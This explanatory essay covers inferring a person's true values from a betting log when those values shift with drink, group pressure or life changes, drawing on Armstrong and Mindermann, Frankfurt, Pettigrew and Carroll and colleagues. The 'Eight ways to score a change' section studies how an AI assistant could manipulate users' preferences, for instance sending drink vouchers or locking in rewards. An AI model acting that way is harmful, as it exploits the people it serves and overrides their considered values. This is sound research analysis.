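When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd, such as a reward of zero with a planner that copies the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner seek the lowest value instead of the highest also adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who wants to win money from someone who wants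 to lose it and gets every decision wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. This conjecture is less secure than the result about signs.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that sober choices count for more than drunk ones. It may well be right, but the analyst has to assume it rather than infer it from the log.

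The paper's appendix applies the same framework to manipulation, including drug injections. The drugged person may be rationally pursuing a new reward, or may have the same reward as before and a planner that no longer serves it. Armstrong and Mindermann find the second description more natural. They propose that an action overrides someone's reward when it leads them to behave in a way that loses a lot of value by that reward. By sober values, a drunk evening of 11 offers loses 10.7 and a sober evening loses 3.0, so drinking does serious damage. By drunk values, the drunk evening gains 6.5 and the sober one only 1.9, so drinking is an improvement. The analyst therefore has to choose which reward to use before applying the test.

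### Four simple rules

An analyst can't reliably identify the person's own values by picking the most common mode in the log. This rule works in the running example, where the person is sober for 90% of offers, but it would fail for someone who is drunk for 60% of offers and hates it.

Taking the earliest mode as the person's own values protects them from later manipulation, but it also holds them to the values they had when they were young. If the log starts when the person is 19 and betting their rent money, the rule would still treat that betting as what they want at 35.

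Treating the calmest mode as the one that reflects a person's own values assumes, without showing it, that calm choices are more their own than excited ones. People often regret what they did when excited, which seems to favour this rule. But a strong sedative would make someone calmer than usual, and few people would say that it brought out their real values.

Another possibility is that the person's own values are their stable preferences. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (2023) models how agents change one another's rankings of options, and tentatively suggests that the "true" preferences are those at which the process settles. The flatmates who urge the person to bet every night are a counterexample. The person's acceptance rate settles at 70%, but only because the pressure never stops.

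### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people can favour some of their own desires over others. Someone may want a drink and also want not to want it. A lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare explains his term "second-order volition" as a wish for a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him, a phrase quoted in course notes from Pomona College. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but does not care which he acts on.

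On this account, whether a drunken bet reflects the person's own values depends on their attitude to it. The drunk reward of 0.85 is not their own if they wake up appalled by the bet, but it may be if they are glad they let go for an evening. Two people with identical logs could have different attitudes, so the analyst has to ask them.

Whether a reward counts as the person's own depends on when they have to endorse it. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that if endorsement counts at the moment of acting, an addict who endorses a craving while it lasts would qualify as acting freely. So would someone who endorses an impulse while intoxicated. If the endorsement has to come earlier, many ordinary people would not qualify, including parents who did not previously want to care so much about a child. Second-order wishes, which are wishes about what to want, also tend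 to change along with the first-order wishes they are meant to judge. When the two conflict, it isn't obvious why the second-order wish should prevail, since the person could resolve the conflict by changing that wish instead.

Conversion under group pressure is the hardest case for this view. Suppose a lonely student joins a strict religious group that keeps its members awake, cuts them off from their families and shames doubters. A year later the student sincerely endorses the group's values. Pettigrew describes a similar example from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The parent comes to love the child, learns what the government did and is glad of it. The parent's approval is real, but the manipulation produced it, so it is poor evidence that the manipulation was acceptable.

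A more demanding test would be to ask the student again after some months away from the group and with full knowledge of its methods. This would remove the most direct influence, but the student would still be under pressure if they spent those months with parents who threatened to disown them unless they recanted.

### Does drink reveal suppressed wishes?

Many people think that sober people hide what they want out of fear or shame and that alcohol reveals it, which is the opposite of what the endorsement view implies. In the betting example, the person might value accepting at 0.85 whether drunk or sober, but when they are sober, the shame they expect to feel afterwards would subtract 2.23. Drink would remove the shame, so the sober mode would be the distorted one.

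This is coherent and fits the choices in the log exactly. Pettigrew discusses a "true self" approach to temptation, which holds that some of a person's apparent preferences come from a baser source and have no authority. Its defenders usually identify the true self with restraint. The idea that people reveal their true selves when drunk makes the same division but identifies the true self with the unrestrained preferences. The approach needs a further argument to show which version is right.

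Two checks could help show whether the person has a hidden wish to bet. The first is how they bet when sober, alone and certain that nobody will find out. If they also accept 70% of bets then, shame in front of others probably explains the sober refusals. If they still decline 80%, it probably doesn't, although they could be ashamed in their own eyes. The second check is whether the drunk betting survives a change of screen design, as a suppressed wish should but an effect of alcohol myopia may not. In the earlier example, changing the colour of the figures to make the likely loss more noticeable than the jackpot cut the drunk acceptance rate to 6%, so the betting looks more like a lapse of attention.

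A hidden wish can be real without being the person's considered view. Someone on a diet may want cake but have decided not to eat it. Both the appetite and the decision belong to them, so if drinking leads them to disregard the decision, their behaviour shows only part of what they value.

The idea that an episode reveals hidden values by removing a fear applies less well to group pressure, which usually adds one. It would still fit a convert who had long believed in private and needed the group's support to admit it. If a taste changes gradually and openly, there may be nothing hidden to reveal.

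### When no earlier self has automatic authority

Some changes of value last, and people do not usually think that the earlier values should overrule the later ones. Paul calls events such as becoming a parent "transformative experiences" because they can change what a person cares about most. Pettigrew explains why this makes it hard to decide whether to have such an experience. A person content without children may know that they would prefer being a parent if they became one. The usual advice is to choose the preferred option, but that leaves open whether they should use their present preferences or their future ones.

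In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves that exist at different times and have different values. He proposes that the self making a decision should use a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. This leaves open how much weight each self should get.

In the betting example, the better option depends on how the two selves are weighted. If the weights are proportional to time, the sober self gets 90% and the average value of accepting is −1.16. Accepting becomes the better option only if the drunk self gets more than 62% of the weight. This threshold assumes that choice consistency is 1 in both modes, which cannot be checked from the log. If drinking halves consistency, the same drunk choices imply a value of 1.69 instead of 0.85, and the threshold falls to 45%. Averaging the selves' values requires a common scale, which IRL does not provide.

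Economists sometimes use the cause of a change in utility to decide which utility should count. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests judging a person's welfare by their initial utility if they gave in to temptation, but by their changed utility if illness or parenthood altered their circumstances. This matches most people's reactions to the easy cases. But the analyst has to know the cause, and the conversion could count as either giving in to pressure or a change in the person's life.

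| | Endorsement on reflection | Hidden wishes | A group of changing selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunken bet | Own if the person approves of it when sober | Own if they would also bet when sober and unobserved | Counts for little if weights follow time |
| Conversion under pressure | Own if they still approve after time away from the group | Own if they had privately believed it before | Counts, unless values produced by pressure get less weight |
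| Gradual change of taste | Own if they are content with it | No clear verdict | Old and new tastes both count |

The three views disagree least about the gradual change. If someone slowly loses interest in betting on football and happily takes up chess, none of the views gives a reason to reject the new taste, although the analyst should check that the person has not just learned that football bets lose money. The views disagree most about the convert, and a log of the convert's choices would not help settle the disagreement.

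### Eight ways to score a change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, formalizes these disagreements for AI assistants that can change what their users want. In the model, a person has a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate an outcome, and a separate reward function for each θ. An assistant's actions can change both θ and the outside world. Carroll and colleagues assume that all the reward functions and their dynamics are known, so any remaining difficulty is not due to poor inference.

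They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight ways of choosing a plan, and the table applies each to an invented case in which the betting app can send a sober person a voucher for free drinks. The person is drunk for all 11 offers that evening if the app sends the voucher, and stays sober otherwise.

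| Method | Values used to score the evening | Would it send the voucher? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Yes: 6.5 against −3.0 |
| Final reward | Those they have at the last offer | Yes: 6.5 against −3.0 |
| Initial reward | Those they have at the start | No: −10.7 against −3.0 |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the voucher | No: −10.7 against −3.0 |
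| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the app may not alter how they change | No |
| Myopic reward | Present values, for the present step only | Indifferent, unless they like the voucher itself |
| Privileged reward | One set that the analyst has picked | No if sober values, yes if drunk values |
| ParetoUD | All sets, none of which may rate the plan below doing nothing | No |

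Real-time reward gives the app an incentive to make the person easier to please, though it may look the most respectful option because it scores each moment by the person's values at that moment. Final reward scores the whole evening by the person's values at the end, which creates the same incentive and makes the result depend on when the record stops. If the app scores the evening at breakfast instead of at the last offer, the person is sober again and the voucher looks like a mistake.

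Initial reward makes the right decision about the voucher only because the person started sober. If the app had learned their values during a drunk evening, it would send vouchers every night to keep them drunk. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that initial reward does not even reliably preserve the values it starts from. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

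ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, avoids harming any of the person's possible selves, so it often recommends doing nothing. Suppose the person is drunk every evening and the app could offer treatment that would keep them sober. By the person's drunk values, a sober evening is worth 1.9 and a drunk one 6.5, so ParetoUD would withhold the treatment. The constrained method is similarly cautious because it rules out all influence, even influence the person would welcome.

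Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story can reverse people's intuitions about the same rewards and probabilities. If the drinks voucher were replaced with lessons that help a shy person enjoy parties, most people would want the app to send them. The paper concludes that a trade-off is probably unavoidable. A designer can either act only when the action is acceptable under every set of values, and so often fail to help, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

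Drunkenness is a temporary bodily state, so it may not seem to belong in this debate. The paper tentatively accepts that hunger, satiation and false beliefs should not usually count as changes of reward, but adds that separating such factors from preferences is very difficult and itself requires value judgements.

### What deleting the app shows

People sometimes show their own judgement of these rewards by restricting their future choices. Deleting the betting app before a party works like the overnight block described earlier, which prevented a loss of 10.7 by sober values but gave up a gain of 6.5 by drunk ones. Under the Boltzmann policy, with the same nuisance penalty of 1, someone who judges the evening by sober values is more than 1,800 times as likely to delete the app as someone who looks forward to betting while drunk.

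That figure is far too high, because people also delete apps for other reasons, such as freeing up space. If one person in 20 would have deleted it anyway, the odds are only about 20 to one. A pattern is more convincing than a single deletion. Someone who deletes the app before parties with alcohol, but not before equally long evenings at the cinema, is probably doing so because they expect to drink.

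Keeping the app is much weaker evidence, since the person may not foresee what they will do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build this possibility into the inference. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because the discounted values are about $3.4 and $3.2, but when day 30 comes they take the $100.

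The model's planner is either a Naive agent, which expects to keep its present ranking, or a Sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts that the ranking will change. In one example, both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. The Naive agent takes the shortest route, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in. The Sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Deleting the app is like taking the longer route, and going to the party with the app installed is like taking the short one.

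Evans and colleagues then gave their model three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one that took the detour to the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model that did not allow for inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, but it shows that many people do not simply count choices, as the most-common-mode rule would.

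Agreement with human judges is limited support for another reason. It suggests that the model captures people's assumptions about temptation, which are the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The model also treats undiscounted utility as what the person really wants. When people saw a single route and no earlier trips, they explained it by temptation less often than by a simple liking or a mistaken belief, such as the walker not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop.

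#### When the sober person chooses the drunk mode

Precommitment can also favour the drunk mode. A shy man may have two drinks before asking someone to dance because he knows he will otherwise lose his nerve. He makes this plan while sober and wants the drink to change his choices. The evening still meets the definition of a manipulated episode, because he would not have asked if sober, but an analyst who discarded it would discard behaviour that he had planned and wanted.

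The evidence therefore comes from the ranking in the plan, not from sobriety alone. An analyst should also ask who prompted the plan. If a partner threatened to leave unless the person deleted the app, the deletion may itself be a response to pressure.

Someone can rank the modes without having the authority to do so. Pettigrew notes that, on many accounts, removing someone's options reduces their autonomy, and a ban set in advance removes options that a later self would have used. He also warns against letting "the dead hand of the past" govern a person for life. A ban that someone sets for one evening raises this worry far less than one they set at age 20 for the rest of their life.

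How the person treats the restriction while drunk is also informative. If they could reinstall the app with one tap but don't, the rewards inferred for the drunk and sober modes may both favour the limit. If they reinstall it at midnight and delete it again in the morning, the two rewards conflict, and the analyst still has to choose between them.

### What to do with flagged steps

An analyst who decides that the sober reward should set the betting limit still has to estimate that reward from an imperfectly labelled log. Dropping every flagged step and running ordinary IRL on the rest introduces a selection bias, because when a method detects drunkenness through heavy betting, most of the steps it wrongly flags are ones where the person was sober but betting heavily.

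Of 1,000 offers in the running example, the person receives 900 while sober and accepts 180 of those. Suppose the method flags all 100 offers received while drunk, but also 60 received while sober, 45 of which the person accepted. Dropping the flagged offers leaves 840 offers and 135 acceptances, so the apparent sober acceptance rate falls from 20% to 16% and the inferred value falls from −1.39 to −1.65.

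| Treatment of the log | Offers counted | Acceptances counted | Apparent sober rate | Inferred sober value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | −1.10 |
| Drop the flagged offers | 840 | 135 | 16% | −1.65 |
| Give each flagged offer a weight of 0.375 | 900 | 178 | 20% | −1.40 |
| True sober offers | 900 | 180 | 20% | −1.39 |

Dropping the flagged steps makes the person look more cautious than they are. The error is almost as large as the one from keeping every step, which makes them look less cautious than they are. A limit based on the result of dropping the steps would block some bets they wanted to make while sober.

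The bias can also reinforce itself. Suppose the analyst refits both modes from the flags, treating the person as drunk for every flagged offer. The drunk acceptance rate becomes 72% and the sober rate 16%, so the drunkenness detector's score for an acceptance rises from 1.25 to 1.50. At the same alarm threshold, the next pass will flag even more of the person's bolder sober evenings.

Down-weighting keeps the flagged steps but weights each by the probability that the person was sober. Here the person was sober for 60 of the 160 flagged offers, so each offer gets a weight of 0.375, and the estimate is almost correct. The refit in expectation-maximisation does the same with a separate weight for every step. Down-weighting is only as accurate as the mode probabilities. If the weight were 0.1, the estimate would be 17%, little better than dropping the steps.

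Flags from a source other than the betting avoid much of the problem. If a wristband wrongly flags 60 sober offers because of hand sanitiser, the person will have accepted about 12 of them. Dropping those offers leaves 168 acceptances in 840, which is still 20%. The sanitiser would cause a bias only if the person bet differently when they used it.

Modelling the flagged steps separately keeps the most information. The analyst estimates a sober reward and a drunk reward, uses both to predict behaviour, and decides afterwards how much weight to give each. With the other two methods, the analyst has to make that decision while cleaning the data. If the person later explains that they drink to dance, or that the wild evenings were the start of a lasting change, the analyst can revise the weight on the drunk reward because the data are still available.
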